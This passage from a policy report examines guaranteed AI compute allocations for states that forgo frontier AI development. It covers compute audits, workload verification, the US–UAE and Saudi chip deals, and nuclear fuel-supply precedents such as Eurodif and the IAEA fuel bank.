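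The treaty would also have to cover what happens after a violation. The host is best placed to switch off the power, but the immunity exists to stop the host from interfering. The simplest solution is probably for the immunity to lapse when the inspectorate, rather than the host, finds a serious breach.

### How an audit of compute would work

The most detailed recent proposal for checking how an organization uses its chips is *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters. It calls for frontier AI companies to report regularly how much of their compute goes to AI research, safety research and customers, and for outside auditors to verify the reports. ("Allocation" means how a company divides its compute, not a guaranteed amount.) The aim is to let companies prove that they are slowing down,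 and a state that forgoes frontier AI would have to prove something similar.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) divides the process into four steps. First, the company logs every job that runs on its chips, including the chip-hours used, the type of chip, the time and the user. For research jobs, the log also identifies the code and datasets. For inference, it records which model ran, how much text it processed, and whether the output was later used to train another model.

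The company then converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours. AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs by whether they contributed to making AI more capable. The company also estimates how much of its hardware was idle, including spare machines and new racks not yet running. In the worked example, 64% of the compute goes to capabilities research and 19% to serving customers. Another 2% serves customers but also produces training data, so it counts toward capabilities too, bringing the capabilities total to 66%.

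In the third step, the company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, its estimated error rate and short descriptions of about 30 projects that it has classed as unrelated to capabilities. These projects are chosen at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it used. Finally, an independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

The random sample is more powerful than its size suggests. Suppose a fraction *f* of the compute in the supposedly harmless category is in the wrong category. The chance that a sample of *n* projects includes at least one of the wrongly classified ones is roughly

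1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

When an auditor checks 30 randomly chosen projects, the chance of finding at least one that is misclassified is about 79% if 5% of all projects are misclassified, but only 26% if 1% are. With a report every two weeks, the auditor would check 780 projects in a year and would almost certainly find a misclassified one even if the share stayed at 1%. These figures assume that misclassified projects are in the log and that the auditor recognizes them.

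A state with 10,000 H100s would have to account for 3.36 million chip-hours every two weeks. The logging could stay much the same, but the categories would have to change. Dean and Larsen count any work that makes AI more capable as capabilities research, so a health ministry that trained an existing model on its patients' records might appear to be doing forbidden work, even though such training is one of the main purposes of the allocation. An agreement with a forgoing state would need separate categories for running approved models, adapting them, training narrow scientific systems and training new general-purpose ones. The hours logged in the last category should be zero, or whatever small amount the agreement permits.

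Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version of their method is robust enough when the company has strong reasons to cheat, but they argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even then. That figure is an estimate, and nobody has tried the complete system on a company or a country. Larsen and Dean (2026) warn in the blog version of the proposal that they are not very confident in any given detail.

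If the 6% is a share of all the compute under audit, it matters more for larger allocations. It would equal 600 chips running all year for a state with 10,000 H100s, and more than 10,000 for a state with 171,000 H100-equivalents, which is 1% of the world total in Stanford's estimate. The uncertainty about the larger state would therefore exceed the smaller state's whole allocation. To address this, an agreement might tolerate a fixed number of unexplained chip-hours instead of a fixed percentage, but states with large allocations would then have to accept stricter audits.

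The agreement would also have to settle who audits the use of the compute. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying The Stack* (2026) proposes making third-party oversight a standard part of AI deployments abroad. The firm helped design the compliance system of G42, an Emirati AI company, and acknowledges that it has an interest in the matter. The paper leaves open how to accredit overseers, prevent conflicts of interest and assign liability for mistakes. These problems would be harder to solve in an agreement between states. Neither the supplier nor the forgoing state would readily trust an auditor picked and paid by the other.

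### What the checks need, and what they can't yet establish

An audit of the logs covers only the chips the auditor knows about. Lifland therefore splits verification into two tasks, confirming that the visible compute was used as logged and confirming that there is no hidden compute. A forgoing state could pass the first test at a foreign data center while its army ran other chips at home. The state would have to declare all its large clusters, including those it had bought with its own money, and inspectors would need an independent way to look for undeclared ones.

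Counting declared chips is the easier part of verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Chips that report their own location would make these visits unnecessary, but they require new technology. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors could verify now or soon.

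It is much harder to prove that something did not happen than that it did, a difficulty that *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) discusses. A record of ten million chip-hours spent running a translation model is good evidence that the state ran that model, but it is not evidence of how the state used chips that are not in the record.

Inspectors could compare the log with a physical measurement that does not depend on it. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a coil around the supply to measure the electric current flowing into an AI chip. He recorded 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference, then fitted a statistical model to only the activities permitted in this experiment, idling and inference. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of training, including deliberately disguised training. In a continuous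 test, it detected all 188 hidden episodes of training, with a median delay of three seconds.

The method depends on the recording of permitted work that the model learns from. An incomplete recording causes constant false alarms, which at least makes the fault obvious. But a corrupt one can cause the monitor to miss training with no sign of a fault, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording process themselves.

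A national data center would also produce many more false alarms than a laboratory. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips, each with its own monitor, would produce about 1,100 an hour. One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate. Combining the signals from many chips should help, since a frontier training run uses thousands of them for weeks. Inspectors would still need a way to handle alarms without stopping permitted work, such as a hospital's, each time one went off.

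Kimpson's experiment treats all training as forbidden, which is a more serious obstacle for a state that forgoes frontier AI. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes between checking that chips run only permitted models and checking that training stays within agreed limits. Checking training limits is arguably harder technically, but it lets some training continue. Lui sees growing interest in concentrating on inference-only checks and warns against relying mostly on them. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives "This compute is only being used for inference and not training" as an example of a claim the field hopes to make provable.

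If methods for verifying inference-only use become available first, suppliers will be tempted to offer inference-only allocations, like the "dedicated inference capacity" on O'Keefe's list. Such an allocation would be worth much less to a state, which could run other people's models but not train one on its own languages or medical records. Instead, the state could train on a small separate cluster under close human supervision and run the resulting models on the rest of its allocation. Adapting a model takes little compute, so the cluster could be too small to raise concerns about frontier training.

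In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools for verifying AI workloads can't be deployed today, and that an immediate pause on training would probably mean shutting down data centers and relying on inspectors and satellites. An agreement that began now would have to start with chip counts, logs and people on site, and add automatic checks as engineers showed that they worked.

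### How would the state know that it got its share?

The discussion of verification is almost entirely about whether recipient states cheat. These states also have reason to distrust the operator, since they give up a frontier program for a service whose quality only the operator can observe directly. A state can count chips on its own soil, but if they are elsewhere, it needs evidence that it is receiving what it was promised.

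A recipient could use logs of the kind that Dean and Larsen describe to check that it received the compute it was promised. The logs record chip-hours, chip types and times, which is most of what the recipient needs to compare with the agreement. But where a cloud company operates the chips, it also writes the log. The two sides could each keep a copy and sign every entry, so that neither could alter the record later.

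The state could also test the service. EU law already defines an "acceptance test", which determines whether a new EuroHPC supercomputer meets its specification. The state might also run a standard job at random times and measure how long it took, since one test at the start would not show that the machine was still available two years later. Once a month, it could request its whole allocation at once. If each of these monthly tests lasted an hour, they would use only 0.14% of the year's chip-hours.

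A total of chip-hours is a poor definition of delivery because it doesn't show when the chips are available. Ten thousand chips running all year provide 87.6 million chip-hours, but so do 20,000 chips that are available only for 12 hours each night. Only the first arrangement could run a national health service, which needs computing at all hours. The agreement would need to specify the chip type, the number available at any moment, the longest acceptable delay and a minimum level of availability. Even a 99% minimum would permit more than 87 hours of complete failure each year. That is enough to take a hospital offline for three days, and extra chip-hours afterwards would do little to make up for it.

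An agreement would also need a rule for unused time. The operators of the LUMI supercomputer take it away from slow projects, which makes sense for a research machine with a long queue. A guarantee should count as delivered when the compute is available, even if the state doesn't use it, but then expensive chips would sit idle in a country that has few programmers at first. The state could lend its idle hours to other users in return for payment or later hours. The agreement would have to limit how many hours a state could save up, because a large balance used all at once could support a large training run.

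If the operator fails to deliver, someone has to decide whether it broke the agreement or just had a power cut. A user of LUMI can take a dispute to a court in Helsinki, but a government that had made a security commitment would want an international tribunal, or at least a court outside the supplier's country.

### Confidential but permitted

A state that forgoes frontier AI would also want to keep much of its computing work confidential. Tax records and patients' files are private, and a defense ministry would object to foreigners reading its translations. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a tradeoff between transparency and security, in which an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also expose information that makes the inspected state less safe. The state might then prefer no agreement to a well-verified one.

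The simplest remedy is to collect less data. Dean and Larsen's logs omit the transcripts of users who have a zero-data-retention agreement, under which the company does not keep their inputs or the model's answers. The auditor still sees which model ran, on which chips and for how long. CSC's *User policy and terms of usage for the Pouta Services*, which covers a different service from LUMI, similarly allows CSC to analyze anonymized user workloads. Such limited records may be nearly enough to check a state that only runs approved models. They work less well for training, because what a model learns depends on the data.

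Some techniques would let an inspector confirm more about how compute is used while seeing less of the computation itself. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed several of them in May at an event hosted by the research organizations FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety.

One way to check how the state uses the compute is to rerun some of its jobs. As each job runs, the state's computers store a short mathematical fingerprint of its inputs and outputs. Inspectors can't learn anything useful from the fingerprint, but the state can't change the job afterwards without changing the fingerprint. Inspectors later choose some jobs at random and rerun them on a sealed machine that both sides have examined. The machine reports whether the results match, and the operators then erase it. Sensitive data, such as patients' records, never has to leave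 the building. Chips differ slightly in their arithmetic, so even honest results may not match exactly, and the two sides have to agree on how large a difference to allow.

Another option is confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data encrypted outside its protected area and signs a statement about the program it is running. This is especially useful for reserved capacity, since a cloud company could host a health ministry's work without being able to read it. The state would still have to trust the chip's designer, usually an American company, and that might not reassure a government worried about American surveillance.

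Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, require less trust. In principle, a state could prove that it had run only a model on the approved list without disclosing any questions or answers. Producing such a proof takes far more computing than the original work and is not yet practical for a large training run.

The state could also divide its work, running school and hospital services on the inspected allocation and keeping its most secret work at home, on a cluster too small to concern inspectors. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow this for clusters of up to 16 H100s, which is enough to translate many diplomatic cables.

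## What do existing compute deals show about the value of a promised share?

Governments already trade AI chips for political concessions. The largest such deal, between the United States and the United Arab Emirates, resembles a compute allocation because it includes a reported number of chips per year, a reported share for one Emirati company and a list of conditions. But the United States wanted the UAE to move away from China, and did not ask it to stay out of frontier AI.

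### Chips in return for leaving China

The bargain began with G42, an AI firm controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. G42 had used equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and owned stakes in Chinese technology firms, which worried the American government.

In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and the two companies signed a binding agreement that the US and UAE governments had helped to negotiate. The text is not public, but *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez 2025) reconstructs some of its terms from public sources. G42 must obey American export law, identify its customers and turn away Chinese ones. A joint committee is supposed to meet quarterly to check compliance, and a breach can lead to financial penalties and arbitration in London. That September, the US government approved the export of advanced chips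 to a facility that Microsoft would run inside G42's data centers.

G42 also removed its Huawei equipment and sold its shares in various Chinese firms. Chavez classes these as voluntary steps that went beyond the agreement. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the larger bargain as an agreement by the UAE to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips and other technology. Either way, G42 gave up equipment it had already installed and investments it already held to get chips it did not yet have.

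The deal grew much larger in May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi and the two governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus there. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such deployment outside the United States. G42 leads the project, and the first phase is a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. The partners in that phase are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank, and its reported cost is $30 billion.

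Under a preliminary agreement, the UAE could reportedly import up to 500,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips a year. G42 would get 100,000, and American companies with data centers in the UAE would get the rest. Chavez expected the export licenses to ban Chinese technology and personnel, require activity logs and give the United States a right to inspect. The UAE also promised to match its spending on AI infrastructure at home with investment in American data centers.

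If a Blackwell chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit format, G42's fifth equals 250,000 H100s a year, or about 1.5% of Stanford's estimate of the world total. The full 500,000 chips equal about 7%.

But "up to" makes the number a maximum. The United States would allow sales of that size without guaranteeing delivery, and the UAE would have to pay for its own chips. G42's fifth is therefore only a share of the permitted sales. The UAE still made expensive concessions to get it. If "matching" means dollar for dollar, a $30 billion cluster in Abu Dhabi commits the UAE to investing another $30 billion in the United States, although it can expect to earn something on that money.

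### What had arrived by late 2026

The first chips took a year to arrive. In November 2025, the United States approved the sale of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or the equivalent, to the UAE and the same number to Saudi Arabia, according to ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026), a Russian trade report. The UAE's allocation was 7% of its reported annual maximum and about a third of G42's share of that maximum. The first batch reached the UAE in May 2026, according to its ambassador in Washington, who is cited in Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. The article doesn't give the number of chips.

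In July 2026, the Commerce Department replaced case-by-case licenses with a list of approved buyers. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the UAE's government agencies, including its armed forces, can receive advanced chips in the UAE without a license, as can G42, the Emirati company Core42 and eight American companies. The rule sets no annual limit, so the reported limit of 500,000 appears to have lapsed for these buyers. Everyone else in the country still needs a license, including state-owned corporations unless the department adds them to the list, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026).

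It is hard to tell why the UAE received this treatment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the country's support for American security interests, including Operation Epic Fury (the US-Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February), and the promise of matching investment. ServerNews, drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, adds an Emirati pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States and a plan by Middle Eastern investors, some of them Emirati, to put $500 million into a cryptocurrency company from which Trump has earned money. Because the UAE offered military help, money and distance from China, nobody can say how much it would have given for the chips alone.

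The war also damaged some of the compute. In March, Iranian attacks hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region still had problems in September. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. Reuters' sources say the rest of the campus will now probably become a network of sites across the country, some of them underground, with air defenses. G42 says work is going as planned. Nvidia says it remains committed to the region (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*).

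As of October 26, 2026, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were still due to start operating before the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. That is 4% of the capacity announced for the campus 17 months earlier. A state that had given up a frontier program in May 2025 in return for compute on this schedule would have kept its promise for a year before receiving any chips.

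### The Saudi version

Saudi Arabia's main AI company is Humain, which the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund owns and the crown prince chairs. It has a plan with Amazon worth over $5 billion for a cluster that Amazon will operate. Under another plan, with Nvidia, Humain will run the data centers itself, starting with 18,000 GB300 chips and aiming for hundreds of thousands of chips within five years. Humain wants to handle 7% of the world's AI workloads by 2030.

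When Chavez wrote in October 2025, Saudi Arabia had no agreement with the United States like the UAE's, and its purchases depended on individual export licenses. The following month both countries received approval for the same number of chips, so the more elaborate Emirati arrangement had not yet produced more compute. It may have helped later, since the UAE moved into a favored export group in July 2026 and Saudi Arabia is not a member, according to Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026). Humain also still needed money. In September 2026 it was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors, though it said its plan for more than 6 gigawatts was on schedule, according to the Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

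### Nobody had to give up frontier AI

None of the published terms of these deals requires a state to forgo frontier development, and neither does the July 2026 rule. Some of the compute is meant for training. Saudi officials describe Humain's first Nvidia cluster as a national asset for training the kingdom's own models. Leicht writes in *The Future of AI Export Deals* that Stargate UAE will have "enough chips to do basically anything" and that G42 wants to train its own models there later.

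The Gulf deals are good evidence that states badly want chips, but weak evidence that chips could persuade a state to forgo frontier AI. G42 switched to suppliers with better hardware, which made its AI ambitions easier to achieve. A state that agreed to forgo frontier AI would give up that ambition, and a new supplier could not make up for the loss.

The deals also make it harder to win a promise of restraint in future, because a government in the UAE's position can already get chips and keep the option of training a frontier model. A supplier would have to offer considerably more than the UAE gets now, or the chip-producing countries would all have to stop selling to states that refuse. Stopping sales is difficult while suppliers compete. ServerNews notes that Huawei tried to sell the UAE its own AI chips while the Americans were still hesitating.

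That rivalry also explains some of the UAE's bargaining power. The United States wanted Gulf data centers to run on American technology and was willing to provide access to chips in return. If the United States and China both joined an agreement, neither would have the same reason to offer more than the other. They might then offer smaller states less, and those states might find it harder to refuse them.

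### Could a state just buy the compute?

For most countries, this objection has become stronger since 2024. American rules require a license to export advanced AI chips anywhere, but according to the July notice in the Federal Register, the Commerce Department enforces this only for certain groups of countries, for companies headquartered in some of them, and for buyers in the UAE who are not on the list. In May 2025, the Trump administration rescinded a January rule that would have capped chip exports to many countries. If it has the money, a government outside the restricted groups can now order or rent chips without giving up anything in return.

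But permission to buy does not give the state priority over other buyers. The July rule promises the UAE license-free access "without compromising U.S. digital infrastructure buildout", which suggests that U.S. needs would come first in a shortage. Chip makers are already working near capacity, as Europe 2031's forecast points out, and demand is high. OpenAI alone has announced plans for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems and another 10 of custom chips, according to *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (2026), from the Washington-based institute AGSI.

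A guarantee is a kind of insurance against such a shortage, and its value is easy to work out for a simple case. Suppose a state needs 10,000 H100s all year, which is 87.6 million chip-hours, and can normally rent them for $2 an hour. Its bill would be about $175 million. Suppose also that each year brings a one-in-four chance of a shortage that triples the price. A guarantee at the normal price would save nothing in an ordinary year and $350 million in a year of shortage, so on average it would be worth about $88 million a year, or half the ordinary bill. More generally,

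yearly value = *p* × *h* × *Q* × (*S* − *N*)

where *p* is the chance of a shortage, *h* is the chance that the supplier keeps its promise during one, *Q* is the number of chip-hours, and *S* and *N* are the prices in a shortage and in normal times. The prices and the one-in-four chance are invented, but the formula shows what the argument depends on. If *p* is close to zero, the critics are right and the guarantee is redundant.

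The guarantee is worth most when other customers are offering the supplier three times the price, which also gives the supplier a strong reason to break it. If the probability that the supplier delivers, *h*, is only one half, the guarantee in the example loses half its value. A recipient should therefore care as much about the penalty for non-delivery as about the number of chips.

The formula probably understates the value of a guarantee for services that can't stop. It assumes the state could still buy compute in a shortage at some price, but all the suitable chips may already be committed to other buyers under long contracts. A ministry that has moved its hospitals onto an AI system would then have no chips to run the system on, however much it was willing to pay.

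The formula also leaves out any subsidy. If the supplier gives the compute away, the state also saves the $175 million it would ordinarily pay. But the supplier could provide that saving just as well in cash, which a poor state might prefer. The UAE, by contrast, had the money and lacked only permission, which the United States could grant at no expense to itself. An agreement that offered every state the same kind of promise would give many of them something they didn't need.

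### Could a state use what it was given?

A promised share has little value to a country that lacks the electricity or staff to run it. Leicht warns that the worst export deals "sell useless computing infrastructure to countries who can't run it". He thinks many governments have no real plans for the data centers that foreign companies offer to build for them.

Electricity is the most immediate problem. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, finds that what matters most in building AI data centers is "time to power", the wait before a site has the electricity it needs. Even rich countries struggle with this. The International Energy Agency estimates that grid constraints could delay around a fifth of planned data center projects. AGSI cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans oppose an AI data center in their own area. At full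 capacity, the campus in Abu Dhabi could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

This problem grows with the size of the share. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, 10,000 of them need 14 megawatts, which many countries could supply from an existing power station. A share of 171,000 H100-equivalents, or 1% of the world total, would need about 240 megawatts if it consisted of H100s, more than the first stage of Stargate UAE. Newer chips would need less power to provide the same computing power.

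In a 2026 World Bank trade model, the cost of producing compute differs by only 12–20% between countries, so compute that costs $100 million a year in the cheapest country would cost no more than about $120 million elsewhere. A supplier therefore can't easily claim that a data center in a poor country would be far too expensive. But the poor country also wouldn't save much by having one. If its grid needs years of work, it can take its share as reserved capacity abroad and pay very little more.

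Reserved capacity doesn't solve the shortage of people with the skills to turn computing time into systems that nurses or tax inspectors will use. Leicht says that exporters prefer building data centers to sending engineers to fit AI into a country's existing systems, which is slower and harder. He wants the American government to direct its support to that integration work. An offer of compute to a state that forgoes frontier AI has the same weakness, because a number of chips looks more impressive in a treaty than a team of engineers.

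A country may also guess wrong about what it will need. It might ask for one large training cluster, then find five years later that it needs many small sites that can respond quickly to factories. Leicht notes that a single project can't serve both purposes well. A state that forgoes frontier AI is somewhat less likely to make this mistake, because it has already ruled out the training that needs the largest clusters. The state would still be wise to ask for a right to change the form and location of its share as its needs become clearer.

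Modest deals may suit most countries better than the Emirati model. Leicht's example is Stargate UK, which provides 20,000 H100-equivalents reserved for specific public-sector uses. Britain hasn't promised to forgo anything in exchange, but a state that did would want a similar design, with a known amount of compute tied to services its government has already chosen.

A state that can't use its share today might also want a promise of compute for later. A right that starts in three years gives the state time to train people and connect the power, and the supplier doesn't have to give up any chips in the meantime. But the delay also makes the promise less believable, since a different government may be in office when the state asks for its compute.

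### Could someone cut it off?

The US government can cut off access to AI quickly. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats this as part of a de facto licensing system. A health service that relied on those models would have lost them for 19 days, or about 5% of the year. Even the weak 99% availability standard discussed earlier would allow less than four days of downtime a year.

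This episode gives a state a reason to want its own compute, provided it also has a model. The order stopped a company from offering a service, so a ministry running a downloaded model on its own chips could have continued, though with a weaker model than the ones Anthropic withdrew.

Under the other decision, the United States has required licenses since November 19, 2026, for advanced AI chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips abroad that they couldn't import. Unnamed sources told *The Business Times* that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely.

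That is encouraging for a supplier, because it suggests that withdrawing compute would hurt a state that broke its promise. But it should alarm a recipient, because the United States can control what goes into these data centers without owning them or governing the countries where they stand. Even a state that kept its promise might lose compute by accident. If its share were in a data center that also served Chinese companies, the operator might need an American license to replace worn-out chips.

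The UAE's access to chips is less secure than its new status suggests. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, nine months after it began, unless the Commerce Department decides otherwise. To keep it, they must become American companies or apply again. G42 is planning a long-term business around chips that will last for years, but its permission expires before the newest ones are a year old. If the companies become American, the UAE will keep its chips by giving up part of its control over the firm that runs them.

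A state that depends on a supplier is also exposed to that supplier's commercial troubles, even if every government keeps its promises. In November 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) described how turmoil at Nvidia could complicate AI plans across the Gulf.

Leicht reports that some countries have a policy of reducing American influence over their supply chains, and that they become more suspicious of an AI deal the more openly Washington supports it. He also doubts that the compute American companies advertise as "sovereign" really is. It gives a country more control than a chatbot subscription does, but the country still needs maintenance and new models from abroad.

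The usual reply to concerns about dependence is that these countries already depend on foreign suppliers. Without an agreement, a state can lose its models or chip supply within hours and have no claim against anyone, whereas a guarantee would make the cutoff a breach. But the penalties and London arbitration in the Microsoft–G42 agreement exist largely to let Microsoft enforce G42's obligations outside Emirati courts, rather than to protect the buyer. A state that gave up frontier AI would need similar rights against its supplier, with compensation large enough to matter to a government that wanted the chips back.

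The UAE would also be protected by hosting chips that American companies own. Under the reported split, these would make up four-fifths of the chips on its territory, so a serious quarrel would put the companies' property at risk as well as the UAE's supply. This leverage may grow, because increasing constraints on building in the United States could push a meaningful share of future AI capacity abroad, according to a Brookings analysis that AGSI cites. But this protection is available mainly to states with land, power and money to spare. A small country with a few thousand chips in someone else's data center would have no comparable leverage, and would have to rely on the agreement's terms and the other members' willingness to enforce them.

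## Have guaranteed supplies persuaded states to give up a technology before?

Nuclear fuel is a closer comparison than the Gulf chip deals for a bargain that asks a state to give up a technology. Most power reactors need enriched uranium, in which the share of the isotope uranium-235 has been raised from 0.7% to somewhere under 5%. The same equipment can enrich uranium to about 90%, which is weapons grade. A state can also get bomb material by reprocessing used fuel to extract plutonium. Suppliers have spent decades offering other countries dependable fuel in the hope that they would not build their own enrichment or reprocessing plants.

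The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows states to enrich uranium under inspection, and very few have agreed to give this up.

### Iran's tenth of a French plant

Eurodif, a joint venture set up in 1973, enriched uranium at a single plant in France for the countries that paid for it. Belgium, Iran, Italy and Spain were France's partners. Only the French operated the plant, so the others could buy fuel without learning how to make it. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*, the shah's government lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion in 1974, which would have entitled Iran to buy 10% of the plant's output, and paid another $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment.

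Iran never received any of the uranium, and it cites the episode as proof that foreign suppliers are unreliable. However, the revolutionary government that took power in 1979 initially had no interest in nuclear power, and it cancelled the agreement and stopped paying in the same year that the plant started up. The two countries then disputed the debt until the end of 1991, when a settlement gave Iran $1.6 billion for the loan and interest. American consumer prices had nearly tripled since 1974, so this was worth much less than the original billion. By then Iran wanted the uranium after all, but France replied that the contract had expired in 1990 and refused to deliver.

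Iran still held an indirect 10% stake in the plant, through its 40% share of Sofidif, a holding company that owned 25% of Eurodif. But the 1991 agreements gave Iran no access to the technology and no right to take enriched uranium (French Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2007). Iran was entitled to dividends, but France blocked them in 2007 under United Nations sanctions.

Iran's shares in Eurodif were worth little on their own, so a state offered part of a data center abroad would also need a separate right to computing time. That right would need an acceptable expiry date and a rule for what happens if one government cancels it and the next wants it back. Eurodif is weaker evidence on whether guaranteed supplies can persuade a state to give up a technology, because the shah's government joined as an investor and not in return for a promise to forgo enrichment.

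Later offers did ask for a promise to give up enrichment. In the mid-2000s, Russia proposed a joint venture to enrich uranium on Russian soil if Iran would give up enrichment at home, and Iran gave mixed answers. In February 2026, the American envoy Steve Witkoff offered Iran free fuel for its research reactors. Witkoff said the Iranians called the offer "an assault on our dignity", and he concluded that enrichment was all they had ever wanted.

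The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Negotiations with Iran* (2026) disputes his reading. Iran has long treated enrichment as a sovereign right, and it had little reason to expect the fuel to keep coming. The United States had abandoned an earlier nuclear deal while Iran was complying with it, and had joined Israeli strikes on Iran in June 2025 during negotiations. Witkoff had also apparently not considered that American fuel would require a nuclear cooperation agreement, which Congress could block. The United States and Israel attacked two days after the last round of talks. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026) reports that in November the head of Iran's security council was still refusing to send a "single atom" of its enriched uranium abroad.

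The 2015 deal that did restrain Iran for a while let it keep enriching uranium. Iran agreed to enrich to no more than 3.67% and accepted other limits in return for relief from sanctions. The limits were meant to keep it at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. In 2018 the American director of national intelligence judged that Iran was complying. President Trump withdrew from the deal three months later, and by June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%.

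Acton (2026), in *The Latest Iran Deal Ignores the Lessons of the Past*, attributes the success of the 2015 deal to its 159 pages of detail. He contrasts it with a 2003 agreement, in which Iran promised to suspend "all uranium enrichment" but kept making centrifuge parts and uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. Iran thought this was allowed, the European governments thought it wasn't, and the agreement collapsed in less than a year. A promise to forgo "frontier training" could lead to the same dispute. A state might collect training data, or test a new method on a small model, and insist that this wasn't frontier training.

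### A fuel bank that nobody has used

One answer to Iran's complaint is to put the fuel under the control of an international body. The IAEA's board authorized a fuel bank in December 2010, and it opened in October 2019 at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. The IAEA owns the stock and says it holds 90 metric tons of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, enough to make fuel that would power a large city for three years. The IAEA lists the United States, the European Union, Kuwait, Norway, Kazakhstan, the United Arab Emirates and a private foundation, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, among the donors.

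A state can buy from the bank only if exceptional circumstances have interrupted its fuel supply and it has no other source. It must also have a full safeguards agreement with the IAEA, and the agency's board must have no open questions about its compliance. These conditions exclude Iran, the country whose enrichment has worried suppliers most.

No state has asked for any of the uranium since the bank opened, according to the plant's operator, cited in The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. This suggests that the ordinary market has worked well enough, in which case the guarantee adds little to what states already had. It doesn't make the bank a failure, since an emergency reserve can go unused without having failed. The chance of a shortage, *p* in the earlier formula for the value of a guarantee, has been low for reactor fuel but is probably a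 lot higher for AI chips.

The IAEA's fuel bank doesn't show whether guaranteed supplies persuade states to forgo enrichment, because a state that builds an enrichment plant remains eligible if it meets the other conditions. The IAEA presents the bank as consistent with every member's right to develop nuclear energy. Limiting the bank to states that renounced enrichment would have tested the idea, but governments that resented the condition might have refused to approve the bank.

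The fuel bank's ownership is still a useful model. France hosted and operated Eurodif and was also a party to the dispute with Iran. At the fuel bank, by contrast, the IAEA owns the uranium and applies published criteria, while Kazakhstan provides the site. A state that gave up frontier AI but feared an American or Chinese cutoff might accept a compute reserve on similar terms. The reserve would have to be much larger relative to demand, since the bank's 90 tons of uranium would not supply many countries during a general embargo.

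### The Emirati promise and the states that didn't follow

The United Arab Emirates is the clearest case of a state giving up uranium enrichment in return for nuclear trade. American companies can export reactors or fuel only to countries that have a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, called a 123 agreement after section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. The UAE signed one in May 2009, and it took effect that December for 30 years. The UAE pledged that it "shall not possess sensitive nuclear facilities within its territory" and would not enrich or reprocess there (Kerr and Nikitin 2026, *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*). Before receiving any exports, it also had to accept the Additional Protocol, which lets IAEA inspectors look for undeclared nuclear work. If the UAE breaks the pledge, the United States can end cooperation and demand its material and equipment back.

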